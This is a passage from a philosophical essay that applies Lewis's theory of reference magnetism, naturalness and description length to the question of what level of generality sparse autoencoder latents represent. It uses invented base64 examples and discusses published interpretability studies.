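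Training history could still rule out some candidates that the network's dispositions leave open. On another internet, strings that look exactly like base64 could be written in a different code. A network trained there could have the same weights as ours and respond to every text the same way. An externalist could say that its latent represents the other code, just as "water" refers to XYZ on Twin Earth.

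History helps much less with the question of level. Every base64 digit in the training data was also a piece of base64 text, so both properties were present whenever a digit activated the latent. Philosophers of language call this the qua problem. Someone who introduces the word "tiger" by pointing at a tiger is also pointing at a mammal and an animal. To choose among these, we have to go back to fit and ask which other things the speaker would call a tiger or, for a latent, which other tokens activate it.

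### Two latents and three labels

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A text contains some ordinary prose and 100 base64 tokens, 30 of which are digits. Latent 1, from a small dictionary, activates on 96 of the base64 tokens, including 28 of the digits, and on 4 tokens outside base64. Latent 2, from a larger dictionary, activates on 29 of the digits and on 1 token outside base64.

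The feature has three candidate labels. "Base64 text" has a definition of length 3, and "digit in base64" has one of length 5. The third is a grue-like label that applies to base64 text, except in documents that contain a certain serial number, where it applies to Hebrew script. No document in the sample contains that number, so this label agrees with "base64 text" on every sampled token. Its definition has length 9.

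To measure fit, we can treat an activation as applying a predicate to a token, and the absence of one as withholding it. An error is then a token on which the latent is active and the property is absent, or the latent is inactive and the property is present. The lowest score wins:

Score = errors + w × length

If latent 1 represents base64 text, it wrongly omits 4 tokens and includes 4, for a total of 8 errors. If it represents digits in base64, it wrongly omits 2 digits and includes 68 other base64 tokens and 4 tokens outside base64, for a total of 74 errors. The table gives the results when w is 1.

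| Label | Length | Errors, latent 1 | Score, latent 1 | Errors, latent 2 | Score, latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 text | 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| Digit in base64 | 5 | 74 | 79 | 2 | 7 |
| Grue-like variant | 9 | 8 | 17 | 72 | 81 |

Latent 1 represents base64 text, and latent 2 represents digits in base64. Eligibility matters only for choosing between "base64 text" and its grue-like variant, which have the same number of errors. We could also choose between those two without eligibility, by adding the serial number to a document and checking whether latent 1 starts responding to Hebrew script.

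How general a feature each latent represents depends on which category best fits its activations. Latent 1 is active on too many non-digit tokens to represent digits, and latent 2 is inactive on too many base64 tokens to represent base64 text in general. The two results are compatible, as are the meanings of "dog" and "labrador".

### How far the weight can move the level

A large enough w would make latent 2 represent base64 text as well. The label "base64 text" has 70 more errors than "digit in base64", but its definition is 2 units shorter, so it has the lower, and so better, score when 2w is greater than 70, or w is above 35. At a weight of 36, "base64 text" scores 180 and "digit in base64" scores 182.

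A weight that large would override obvious facts about use elsewhere, which is the same mistake as making "Europe" refer to a rectangle. If a latent were active on all 30 digits and on nothing else, "digit in base64" would fit it perfectly. But at a weight of 36, that label would score 180, and "base64 text" would win with a lower score of 178 despite 70 errors.

The weight w can't be too small either. We could remove latent 1's 8 errors by listing the tokens as exceptions in the definition. If each exception adds 4 units of length, the list adds 32w to the length penalty and removes 8 errors, so the longer definition scores better if w is below 0.25. The same limit applies to latent 2, where listing both exceptions adds 8w and removes 2 errors. For w between 0.25 and 35, the referents of both latents are the ones in the table. Lewis thought the exchange rate between fit and eligibility was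 vague, but that vagueness would have to be very large to change these referents.

The formula gives a different result for systematic exceptions. The Arabic-script latent, for example, is inactive on the definite article. Suppose a text contains 40 instances of the article, and adding "except the definite article" to the label carries a penalty of 4 units. The exception removes 40 errors and adds a penalty of 4w, so it belongs in the content whenever w is below 10. But we can't use the formula to determine whether the gap is a quirk of how the SAE divided Arabic script, because the formula takes the latent's activations as given and finds the best label for them.

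All these limits depend on how much text we use. With ten times as much text in the same proportions, the weight needed to change latent 2's referent rises from 35 to 350, because there are ten times as many errors while the definitions stay the same length. With enough text, eligibility matters only between labels with nearly the same error rate. This is close to the tie-breaking role that Chalmers gives naturalness in his work on reference magnets.

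The result also depends on counting inactivity as evidence. If we count only the tokens on which a latent is wrongly active, "base64 text" and "digit in base64" have one error each for latent 2, and the broader label scores better at any positive weight because it is shorter. But "any token" would then have no errors for any latent, so inactivity must count for something, though not much. If w is 1, latent 2 still represents digits as long as wrongly staying inactive is at least a thirtieth as bad as wrongly activating.

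Cappelen and Dever's work suggests a reason to count it. They adapt Timothy Williamson's idea that a good interpretation maximises knowledge, and apply it to what the interpreter can learn. Both labels are true on 29 of the 30 occasions when latent 2 activates. But a researcher who knows that the latent represents digits learns more from each activation than one who knows only that it represents base64 text.

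Treating activation as on or off requires choosing a cut-off. For the real Arabic-script latent, Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens that barely activated it and 98% of those with an activation value above 5. Raising the cut-off would remove many false activations but could also make the latent count as inactive on some Arabic text. For the Golden Gate latent, a different cut-off could even change the level of the best label. Eligibility can't determine the cut-off, because a label's definition is the same length at every activation strength.

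### Scoring the latents together

Lewis's theory ranks whole interpretations, so scoring each latent separately may seem to misapply it. Perhaps we should assign referents to all the latents at once, as part of a single theory of the network, and let the best theory determine the level.

Choosing the lowest-scoring label for each latent also gives the lowest total, which is 11 + 7 = 18 for latents 1 and 2. Adding up the scores can therefore change which labels we choose only if the label for one latent affects the score of a label for another.

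Shared definitions are one way this could happen. Once the theory has defined base64 text, "digit in base64" might need only 2 more units of length instead of 5. The total length for the two labels then falls from 8 to 5 and the combined score from 18 to 15, while the referents stay the same. In a larger dictionary with separate latents for digits and other characters in base64, the definitions of both labels would mention base64 text, although no latent represented it. A general property can therefore be useful for describing a network even if it isn't the content of any one latent.

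The total still favours smaller dictionaries. Suppose the larger dictionary also has a latent 3, which is active on 68 of the 70 base64 tokens that are not digits and on 2 tokens outside base64. It has 4 errors and a label of length 5, so its score is 9. Latents 2 and 3 then have a total of 16, compared with 11 for latent 1 alone. A dictionary with no latents would have the best total, 0, because the sum doesn't measure how much a dictionary captures about the network. We could add a term for this, as measures of description length do for a whole dictionary, but the new term would then largely determine which level we choose.

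Lewis's fuller account of language offers a better version of the reply, because it starts with the truth conditions of whole sentences and lets the best grammar determine the parts and their meanings. Similarly, we could start with the network's activations and behaviour and let the best overall theory determine the latents and their contents together. We would then no longer need a fixed list of expressions.

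We also have unusually good data for such a theory. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis imagines working out what someone called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Lewis did not regard this as realistic, because nobody has all those facts about a person. Chalmers points out that this is more realistic for AI systems, since we can have nearly complete knowledge of their computations. If several dictionaries still seem equally good, a lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason.

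But it isn't clear what should correspond to the truth conditions of sentences. The network's output is one candidate, but it doesn't narrow the choice of dictionary enough, because Braun and colleagues found that quite different dictionaries can preserve a network's predictions. Requiring a dictionary to preserve intermediate activations as well narrows the choice further, but dictionaries of several sizes can still do this reasonably well, with different trade-offs between accuracy and the number of latents. The choice of level then depends on what makes one theory better than another.

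Lewis faced the same difficulty in 1975, before he introduced natural properties. In a passage Williams quotes, he says that facts about the meanings of parts of sentences are "no more objective than our notion of a best grammar". Natural properties later gave him a standard of simplicity that didn't depend on our preferences. We could use that standard to choose between dictionaries only if it ranked base64 text against the digits and letters in it, all of which are respectable properties. The lengths of 3 and 5 in the example can't provide this ranking because they were stipulated, not derived from definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties.

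## Whether a general property is more natural than a specific one

Fit alone determined the level of both invented base64 latents. Naturalness can affect the level only when fit leaves it open. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck at coloured patches, and every patch it ever sees is scarlet. "It responds to red" and "it responds to scarlet" fit its history equally well. Similarly, if a child who has met no animals except dogs calls them all "woof", the child's use of the word so far fits both "dog" and "animal". Magnetism can determine the level in these cases only if one level is more natural than the other.

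### Defining a species and defining a genus

Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its definition. One of the two obvious ways to define properties at neighbouring levels is the traditional one, which defines a species by naming its genus and adding a difference, a feature that separates the species from the rest of the genus. If "animal" and "canine" are basic predicates, a dog is anything that is animal and canine. That definition takes one connective, while "animal" takes none, so by this method the general property is more natural.

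If the species are basic instead, "dog" takes no connectives, and "animal" becomes "dog or cat or horse or …", which takes n − 1 connectives for n species, or 999,999 for a million species. The specific property is now far more natural than the general one, although only the choice of basic properties has changed.

Treating both the general and the specific property as basic would make them equally natural, but Lewis wanted just enough perfectly natural properties to describe the world without redundancy. Once we have said which species each thing belongs to, adding that some of them are animals is redundant.

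Another problem, which Leibniz noticed, is that genus and difference can be swapped. If a human is a rational animal, we can take "animal" as the genus and "rational" as the difference, or the other way round. The definition is the same length either way, so counting connectives ranks "human" below both of its parts but doesn't determine which part is the level above.

In Lewis's theory neither "dog" nor "animal" is basic, because both need definitions in terms of physics. If D is the degree of naturalness, the two kinds of definition give only upper limits:

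D(dog) ≤ D(animal) + D(difference) + 1

D(animal) ≤ D(dog) + D(cat) + D(horse) + … + (n − 1)

Each line gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest definition. Under the first line, the shortest definition of "dog" could still be shorter than that of "animal", for example if it doesn't mention animals. Under the second, "animal" could still have a shorter definition than any of the species.

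Even if we agreed on the basic properties, the choice of connectives could reverse the ranking of levels, as it did with "exactly one of F and G". Suppose P, Q, R and S are basic. The property "P and R and S" is more specific than "P or Q", since anything that has the first also has the second. The specific property takes two connectives. In a language with "or", the general property takes only one, so it is more natural. In a language with only "and" and "not", the general property becomes "not (not P and not Q)", which takes four, so the specific one is more natural.

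Sider (1995), in *Sparseness, Immanence, and Naturalness*, adds that a disjunction should perhaps count as more complicated than its length suggests, because disjunctive properties correspond poorly to real divisions in the world. If each "or" counted as three connectives, the general property would again count as less natural, with three connectives to the specific property's two. Sider sees no way to settle how much more a disjunction should count. One could choose a language to suit a particular purpose, as when measuring description length, but that choice would then help determine the level of generality.

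### Infinite definitions

The calculations so far assume finite definitions, but Sider doubts that many of the properties we want to compare have them. Perhaps any two physically identical worlds must have the same dogs, yet no finite formula of physics picks out the dogs. An infinite formula might do it by listing every physical arrangement that would make something a dog. Another might do the same for animals, and Sider expects all such definitions to have the same infinite length, so dog and animal would count as equally natural.

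Green and grue would too, which is a much worse problem for Lewis. The argument against scrambled interpretations would also fail, because adding a permutation to an infinite definition doesn't make it longer.

One reason to expect infinite definitions to be common is that a language with countably many basic words has only countably many finite formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, this suggests that if only countably many perfectly natural properties have instances, all but countably many of the properties that have instances are infinitely complex. English also has only countably many words, so this doesn't prove that "dog" or "green" lacks a finite definition, but a defender of Lewis can't simply assume that they have one.

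Sider also considers a possible world he calls Onion, after an example of David Armstrong's. Every property of a single thing there is a structure built from simpler properties, with no simplest ones at the bottom. Because there are no perfectly natural properties of this kind to start from, most properties at Onion have no definition, not even an infinite one, so judging naturalness by definition length makes them all equally natural. Sider thinks they should instead form an endless series in which each is more natural than the last. He adds that our own world could be like this, since the "atoms" of chemistry turned out to have parts, and so did some of those parts.

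Sider admits he hasn't shown that philosophers' uses of naturalness depend on how we measure a property's distance from the basic ones. If they don't, some ambiguity in the measure would be tolerable. But whether a general property is more natural than a specific one does depend on the measure, as the example with P and Q illustrates. A measure good enough to reject grue could still be too imprecise to choose between dog and animal.

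### Red, scarlet and 3.12 grams

Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. This relation doesn't fit the pattern of genus and difference because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains, no independent property can be added to red to get scarlet. Red also doesn't look like an ordinary disjunction, such as "red or round". Red and round have little in common, and something can be both, whereas scarlet and burgundy resemble each other, and nothing can be both all over. Some philosophers nevertheless identify a determinable with the disjunction of its determinates.

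Mass is also a determinable, and its place in physics makes it a good test for definition length. If the specific masses are basic, having a mass of 3.12 grams has degree 0, while having mass is a disjunction with one entry for every possible value, which is infinitely long if mass varies continuously. The result is reversed if the basic property is instead a relation between objects and numbers, "the mass of x in grams is r". An object then has mass if some number is its mass in grams, which is a short definition. The definition of having a mass of 3.12 grams is longer because it must also specify the number. Most real numbers have no finite definition, so most specific masses would have none either.

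Neither starting point is obviously right. It is hard to believe that grams are part of the world's basic structure, though relations such as "x is 3.12 times as massive as y" avoid this problem. Many philosophers prefer to start with specific values. In the abstract of *Fundamental determinables* (2012), Jessica Wilson calls it a common assumption that anything fundamental is maximally determinate, and quotes Lewis, who thought the properties that characterise things completely are "highly specific".

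One argument for the assumption is that having a mass of 3.12 grams guarantees having mass, but not the reverse. Once we have listed the specific masses, there seems to be nothing to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a one-way guarantee is too weak to prove that one property depends on the other. Steven French points out that having mass also guarantees having some specific mass. He thinks that those who exclude determinables (general properties such as mass) from the fundamental level still need to explain what being specific has to do with being fundamental.

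Those who defend determinables also argue that physical laws seem to relate mass and charge in general, rather than specific values of them. Wilson argues that a determinable can be natural because it provides a basis for real, non-gerrymandered similarity among its determinates. In the encyclopedia's causal example, a pigeon named Sophie pecks at anything red, while her cousin Alice pecks only at scarlet. If Sophie pecks at a scarlet patch, "it was red" is a better explanation than "it was scarlet", because she would have pecked at a burgundy patch too. Explaining why Alice pecked requires the specific shade, because she would have ignored any other red.

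Opponents of determinables argue that if a patch's being scarlet is enough to make Sophie peck, its being red contributes nothing. One reply is that the causal powers of red are a subset of those of scarlet, so both can be causes of the pecking. Armstrong changed his mind about whether determinables reduce to their determinates, then returned to his original view.

This dispute doesn't break the tie for the pigeon that has seen only scarlet. If Wilson is right, we have no general reason to rank specific properties above general ones, but her argument doesn't imply the reverse ranking either. Equally specific properties may also differ greatly in naturalness. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, being an equilateral triangle is much more natural than being an isosceles triangle with one side an arbitrary multiple of the other two. Being equilateral might therefore be a good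 candidate for reference even though other, equally specific triangle properties are poor ones.

Showing the pigeon a burgundy patch would be more informative. If it pecks, "red" fits better, and if it doesn't, "scarlet" does.

### Jade

Some pairs of levels do have an obvious ranking. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people were using the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The more specific property, being jadeite, is clearly more natural than being jade, because to be jade is just to be one mineral or the other. According to the encyclopedia, Damour's discovery also suggests that being jade is less natural than being turquoise.

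"Jade" still refers to both jadeite and nephrite, because people had long applied it to both. Enough use can override a preference for natural referents. This limits a pattern that Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, thinks is common. He points out that we often want to interpret earlier speakers as talking about an interesting underlying kind and having some false beliefs about it. For example, people before Einstein falsely believed that simultaneity is not relative, and we don't suppose that they meant a different, duller relation. If we treated "jade" this way, the word would have referred to only one of the minerals all along, and everyone who called the other one jade would have been wrong. But we couldn't use naturalness to choose the mineral, since neither seems more natural than the other.

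A small change to the example makes it the best case for letting naturalness set the level of generality. Imagine a community just like ours before Damour, but in a world where jadeite has always been in place of nephrite. According to the encyclopedia, their word "jade" would express being jadeite. Everything they have called "jade" is both jadeite and jadeite-or-nephrite, so the two candidates fit their usage equally well, and the word expresses the more natural one. However, a causal theory would give the same answer, because jadeite is the only one of the two minerals they have encountered.

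An SAE latent that merges two features through hedging is like the word "jade", which covers two different minerals. A label that names only one of the features will fit the latent badly, however natural that feature is.

Base64 text is a less clear case. Its letters and digits belong to a single encoding, so learning how the letters decode often helps us understand the digits, whereas learning about jadeite helps us much less with nephrite. But letters and digits also differ in ways that are relevant to language modelling, such as what is likely to follow them. Some generalisations hold for base64 text as a whole and others only for its letters or its digits, so we have no clear reason to call either level more natural.

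### Natural properties outside physics

One way to avoid infinite definitions, which Williams draws from Jonathan Schaffer's work, is to count some biological and geological properties as perfectly natural. On this view, we should expect perfectly natural properties wherever there are lawlike connections, objective similarities and causes. But dogs and animals both figure in biological generalisations, so "dog" and "animal" could both be basic, with degree 0. They would then be equally natural, though both more natural than a gerrymandered property. To break the tie, we would have to say that only one of the levels supports real laws, and biologists have no obvious reason to accept that.

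Williams has more general worries about treating biological kinds as perfectly natural. Followers of Lewis often hold that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of one another. If being a dog is one of them, there should perhaps be a possible physical duplicate of a dog that isn't a dog, which is hard to believe. The boundaries of biological kinds are also vague, so treating those kinds as perfectly natural seems to put vagueness into the world itself. And if biological properties can be perfectly natural, perhaps semantic properties can be too. Reference might then be perfectly natural, and the theory would no longer explain it in terms of anything else.

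Base64 is a code that people designed, so, like shoes, it might still be difficult to define. If computer science counts as one of the sciences that supply basic properties, "base64 text" is easy to define, but presumably so is "digit in base64".

Another repair is to treat "more natural than" as basic instead of defining it. Williams observes that the usual examples are already comparisons. Green is more natural than grue, being human is more natural than being the image of a human under a permutation, and biological kinds are more natural than kinds of artefact. These judgements don't require a list of perfectly natural properties, or even that any such properties exist, so the repair also works at Onion.

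It doesn't give us a way to compare being an animal with being a dog, though. Williams mentions that some might derive such comparisons from grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts that hold in virtue of it. For instance, a ball is red in virtue of being scarlet. If the grounding property is always the more natural one, a specific property is always more natural than the general one it grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a blob of clay, which has a shape because it has one very particular shape. That particular shape would then be more natural than the property of having a shape. This is hard to reconcile with the connections between naturalness and similarity, laws, induction and reference.

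### A cycle among levels

If naturalness is only a ranking, levels can form a cycle like the one in Williams's example with "rock", "tree" and "human". The orderings in this table are stipulated, though there is some reason to accept each one.

| General | Middle | Specific | Order, most natural first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a shape | Being roughly rectangular | Having one exact, irregular outline | General, middle, specific |
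| Domesticated animal | Dog | Labrador | Middle, specific, general |
| Mineral | Jade | Jadeite | Specific, general, middle |

A language with three words, one for each row, can be interpreted using the general property in every row, the middle one in every row, or the specific one in every row. The general interpretation beats the middle one on shapes and minerals. The middle one beats the specific one on shapes and dogs. The specific one beats the general one on dogs and minerals. Each interpretation loses to one of the others on two of the three rows, so no level is best.

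Assigning each property a numerical degree of naturalness would remove the cycle. If the most natural property in each row has degree 1, the next 2 and the last 3, every interpretation totals 6. If the exact outline has degree 10 instead of 3, the specific interpretation totals 13 and is ruled out. If jade has degree 10 and the outline goes back to 3, the middle interpretation is ruled out instead. The order within each row is the same in all three cases, so the result depends only on the sizes of the gaps, which a ranking doesn't include. We could add these sizes to the basic facts about naturalness, but Williams notes that the more structure we put into a basic notion, the more it counts against a theory to take that notion as basic.

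Williams also wonders whether Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting applies here. Arrow proved that no rule for combining several rankings of three or more options into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of the conditions seem right for interpretations: an interpretation that assigns a more natural property to every word should rank higher overall, and no single word should always determine the result. Williams was unsure about the others, but in a later note he cites Hansen and Morreau, who argue that a version of the theorem does cause trouble.

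The cycle is not a problem if we can choose a referent for each word separately. We could then pick having a shape, dog and jadeite, which come first in their rows, and no other combination would beat them. The cycle is a problem when we have to choose all the referents together. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is roughly like this, because a larger dictionary tends to have more specific latents for many concepts at once. Even if we knew which of any two properties was more natural, we might still have no answer to which dictionary has the most natural contents.

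### Pointing at a tiger

Causal theories of reference face a version of the problem of level. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) summarises Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's account of words like "tiger". Someone fixes the word's reference by applying it to samples, in an initial dubbing and probably in later "groundings". Other speakers borrow the reference from the people they learned the word from. A speaker can have entirely false beliefs about tigers and still refer to them, because the right causal chain connects their use of the word to tigers.

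The qua problem (from the Latin for "as") arises here because the same chain leads back to something that is both a cat and an animal. One response is that the speaker who named the sample also had a description in mind, such as "the species this belongs to". But this brings back descriptions, and we then need to explain how "species" got its reference.

Magnetism seems to offer a way to avoid this. If some of the kinds in the sample are more natural than others, the word could refer to the most natural one without the speaker having to think about species. This helps rule out gerrymandered candidates, such as "tiger before 2050 or lion afterwards". It helps much less to choose between tiger, cat, mammal and animal, which are all genuine kinds. Definition length gives no stable ranking of them, and if several sciences can supply basic properties, the four kinds may be equally natural.

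Suppose we had a good argument that species are the most natural kinds. A word introduced by pointing at one tiger would then mean tiger by default. People could still introduce a word for animals by pointing at a tiger, a frog and a beetle, because no single species would fit all three. If they kept applying a word to tigers and refused to apply it to lions, they would rule out "cat" and "animal" as its meaning, regardless of which kinds are more natural. The default would matter only while there were few samples and nobody had yet had to decide whether the word applied to a contrasting case.

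With a latent, we rarely have to wait for contrasting cases. One property is more general than another only if something could have the first without the second, and we can usually write a text about such a thing and run the network on it. If a latent is active on text about tigers, we can try lions and frogs. The result is hard to interpret if the latent is weakly active on lions and inactive on frogs. "Cat" may then be the right label, or the latent may represent tigers and respond to lions by mistake. Naturalness could decide between these interpretations only if tigers and cats differed enough in naturalness to outweigh a small difference in fit, and none of the measures considered here gives us reason to think they do.

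## Choosing the level by description length

Neither "tiger" nor "animal" is reliably simpler when simplicity is measured in the vocabulary of physics, but someone comparing dictionaries could measure it in bits instead. The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to state a dictionary and then encode the data with it, and the proposal is to prefer the dictionary with the smallest total. Too few latents make the encoding long or inaccurate, while too many make the dictionary take more bits to state.

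This would remove two problems with the scoring formula based on Lewis's theory. Corrections and definitions would both be measured in bits, so we would no longer need the vague weight w. A dictionary with no latents, which had the best total under that formula, would score badly because it would not shorten the encoding of the activations.

### Sending activations to a friend

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend. The sender encodes each vector as a list of latent activation values, and also sends the decoder so that the friend can rebuild the vectors:

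DL = bits for the activation values + bits for the decoder

The researcher sets a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable error, and chooses the SAE with the lowest description length among those whose error is at most ε. This SAE is called the MDL-SAE, for "minimal description length". The error can be the usual reconstruction error, or how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the original vector.

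For one token, the activation values cost at most roughly

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Here L₀ is the average number of active latents, B is the number of bits for each activation value, and D is the dictionary size. Identifying each active latent takes log₂ D bits, which is 10 bits for a dictionary of 1,024 latents. A larger dictionary usually has a lower L₀ but a higher log₂ D.

For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on an average token. With 7-bit values, it needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 entries of the activation vector directly would take 5,376. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for it, but that figure multiplies B, the bits per value, by log₂ D, where D is the number of latents. Their formula adds the two terms, which gives about 2,006 bits,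 so the SAE still needs fewer bits, but by a much smaller margin. As they acknowledge, the comparison also favors the SAE because it loses 7% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

The extreme dictionary could use far fewer bits per token if it had latents only for the vectors that occur in the data. With a billion tokens, log₂ D is about 30, and the description length drops to 37 bits per token. However, the short formula omits the bits needed to describe the decoder, and these rule the dictionary out. A billion directions, each with 768 entries of 7 bits, add 5,376 bits per token.

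Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the decoder's description length as negligible for large datasets because the decoder is sent only once. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, since 25,000 latents add only about 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But the assumption fails if the dictionary grows with the data, which Dorrell shows can happen when nothing limits the number of latents.

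### Strokes and whole digits

They tried the criterion on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with various dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, all to about the same reconstruction error, and found that 5 bits per activation value were enough. In small dictionaries with many active latents, the latents were fragments of digits or patterns spread across the image. In very large dictionaries, they looked like whole digits from the dataset. The description length was lowest in between, where the latents were strokes that several digits share.

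Strokes are a sensible level for describing handwriting. But these SAEs were trained on the images themselves, not on a network's activations, so the result doesn't show how any network represents digits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also mention earlier experiments by Bricken and others on synthetic data, in which entropy, a related measure of information, bounced at the dictionary size with the correct number of features. This is a stronger test, because the researchers had built the data from a definite number of features and so knew the right answer. But we don't know whether a language model has a definite number of features.

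### Two features that may occur together

Ayonrinde and colleagues model feature splitting with two yes-or-no features, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and the other has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, so no two are ever active at once. Like the nine latents for colours and shapes, these three give a sparser code without adding any information.

If a latent is active on a fraction p of tokens, the cheapest code for whether it is active takes an average of

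H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per token. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. H(0.1) is 0.469, so coding the two latents separately costs 0.94 bits. The cost of the three exclusive latents depends on how often A and B occur together. If the features are independent, both are present on 1% of tokens and each occurs alone on 9%. If both are present on 8%, each occurs alone on only 2%.

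| | A and B independent (together on 1%) | A and B together on 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Two latents: average number active | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two latents: bits per token | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Three exclusive latents: average number active | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Three exclusive latents: bits per token | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Sparsity favours splitting in both cases, but description length favours it only when A and B usually occur together. The switch happens when they occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of about 0.16.

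This result is attractive because a common combination seems to deserve its own latent more than a rare one does, but it depends on coding each latent separately. A joint code could use the fact that A makes B likely, or that the three exclusive latents never occur together. The two dictionaries would then have the same description length, 0.94 bits if A and B are independent and 0.68 if they coincide on 8% of tokens, because the active latents in either dictionary determine which are active in the other.

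Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately because they want explanations to have what they call independent additivity, meaning that someone can understand each latent without knowing what the others are doing. A person can't keep track of interactions among thousands of latents, so this is a good reason to want such a dictionary. But it concerns the people reading the explanation, and doesn't show that the network itself treats "A and B together" as a unit.

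Under a different code, the shortest description can also include a broad latent. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals, and half of those concern birds. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.755 bits per token. Replacing them with "bird" and "other animal", as an ordinary SAE would, reduces this to 0.573. If we instead keep "animal" and "bird" but send the bird latent's state only when the animal latent is active, we need 0.569 bits, the fewest of the three.

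Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this hierarchical code is always shorter than the exclusive one, though only slightly for rare features. The hierarchical code favours a dictionary that contains both levels, so description length may not select just one.

### Later work

The clearest later use of the criterion is on images. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. A block is active or inactive as a whole, and an active block's coordinates specify a position within it. The paper's description length has four parts: which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error, and the length of the dictionary's own description divided by the number of tokens.

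Blocks save bits because a single label covers several directions. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE that used the same directions individually would choose 30 out of 3,000, which takes about 239 bits. The coordinates take extra bits, so bigger blocks aren't always better. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity shown. The best block size was between two and four directions, and it fell as the dictionary grew.

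In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, SAEs had divided curves among many latents, each for a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found one block that is active for every orientation, and the position within the block gives the particular orientation. The block corresponds to a general property, like red, and the position to a specific version of it, like scarlet. They conclude that the many separate latents came from the SAE and not from the network. The result shows that one unit can cover all the orientations, but blocks are preferred partly because the code uses few bits to label them.

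Other work is further from testing the criterion. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) reports good reconstructions of small photographs from a dictionary that uses fewer of its directions, and takes this as a sign of a shorter description.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, measure the length of a message by the number of active latents. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents, one for B and one for C. They show that replacing the B latent with one for A and B together lowers the reconstruction error exactly when A and B occur together more often than B occurs without A. With the numbers in the table, the combined latent is better if A and B occur together on 8% of tokens and B occurs without A on 2%. It is worse if A and B are independent,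 since they then occur together on 1% of tokens and B occurs without A on 9%.

Description length gave the same two answers, but the tests differ. Ayonrinde and colleagues' criterion depends on how strongly A and B are correlated, while Mencattini and colleagues' depends on how often they coincide. If A, B and C were independent, and therefore uncorrelated, but each present on 80% of tokens, a combined latent for A and B would still reduce the error. Mencattini and colleagues' model makes strong assumptions, such as perpendicular concept directions, but it gives a reason to doubt that the most economical dictionary must have one concept per latent. In the model, limiting latents to single concepts can never improve the best trade-off between sparsity and error, and often makes it worse.

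None of these studies uses description length to choose the dictionary size of an SAE for a language model. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare one existing SAE with two extremes, which is not enough to find an optimum.

### Lewis on laws of nature

Lewis had used a similar trade-off long before he wrote about reference magnets, in his best-system account of laws of nature. As Sider presents it, the account explains the difference between laws and accidental truths. Presumably it is a law that no solid lump of uranium-235 weighs more than a million pounds. It may also be true that no lump of gold does, but this looks like an accident. The account compares all the true deductive systems, which range from pure logic, which is simple but uninformative, to an almanac that lists every fact, which is informative but complicated. A generalisation is a law if it follows from every system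 that achieves "a best combination of simplicity and strength".

The best dictionary by description length lies somewhere between one with a latent for each activation vector, which is like the almanac, and one with no latents, which is like pure logic.

Lewis's invented predicate F would upset this balance because it lets a whole theory be stated as one short axiom. The best system could then imply every truth without becoming less simple, so every true generalisation would be a law, including the one about gold. Lewis therefore allowed only predicates for perfectly natural properties.

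The same trick works with codes. If the sender and receiver agree in advance that the symbol 1 stands for a particular dictionary of 34 million latents, stating that dictionary takes one bit. Mencattini and colleagues similarly treat the SAE's parameters as shared in advance and leave them out of the description length. This is harmless when they compare dictionaries of a fixed size, but it would remove the main penalty for larger dictionaries. Lewis's remedy isn't practical here, because nobody can define base64 text or a direction in GPT-2 in terms of mass and charge.

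By the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is, so with enough data the choice of language should hardly matter. This doesn't settle the choice between the two dictionaries for A and B, because the theorem applies to the shortest description of any kind, including joint codes. With joint codes, the two dictionaries give the same description length except for the bits needed to state the dictionaries themselves. The difference in the table appears only when we require separate codes, and the theorem doesn't determine whether we should.

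### What moves the optimum

Even with a fixed coding scheme, the best level depends on the amount of data, among other choices. In the example where A and B coincide on 8% of tokens, the third latent saves about 0.25 bits per token. Storing its direction would take 5,376 bits in GPT-2 with 7-bit entries, so adding the latent would shorten the total description after about 21,000 tokens. A split that saved only a millionth of a bit per token would need more than five billion tokens. More data therefore justifies finer latents, even though the network stays the same.

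These figures assume that the sender writes out the third direction entry by entry. But that direction is the sum of the other two, so if the language could express "latent 1 plus latent 2", the sender would need about 30 bits to pick out those two from 25,000. After roughly 120 tokens, the third latent would then have saved as many bits as its description takes.

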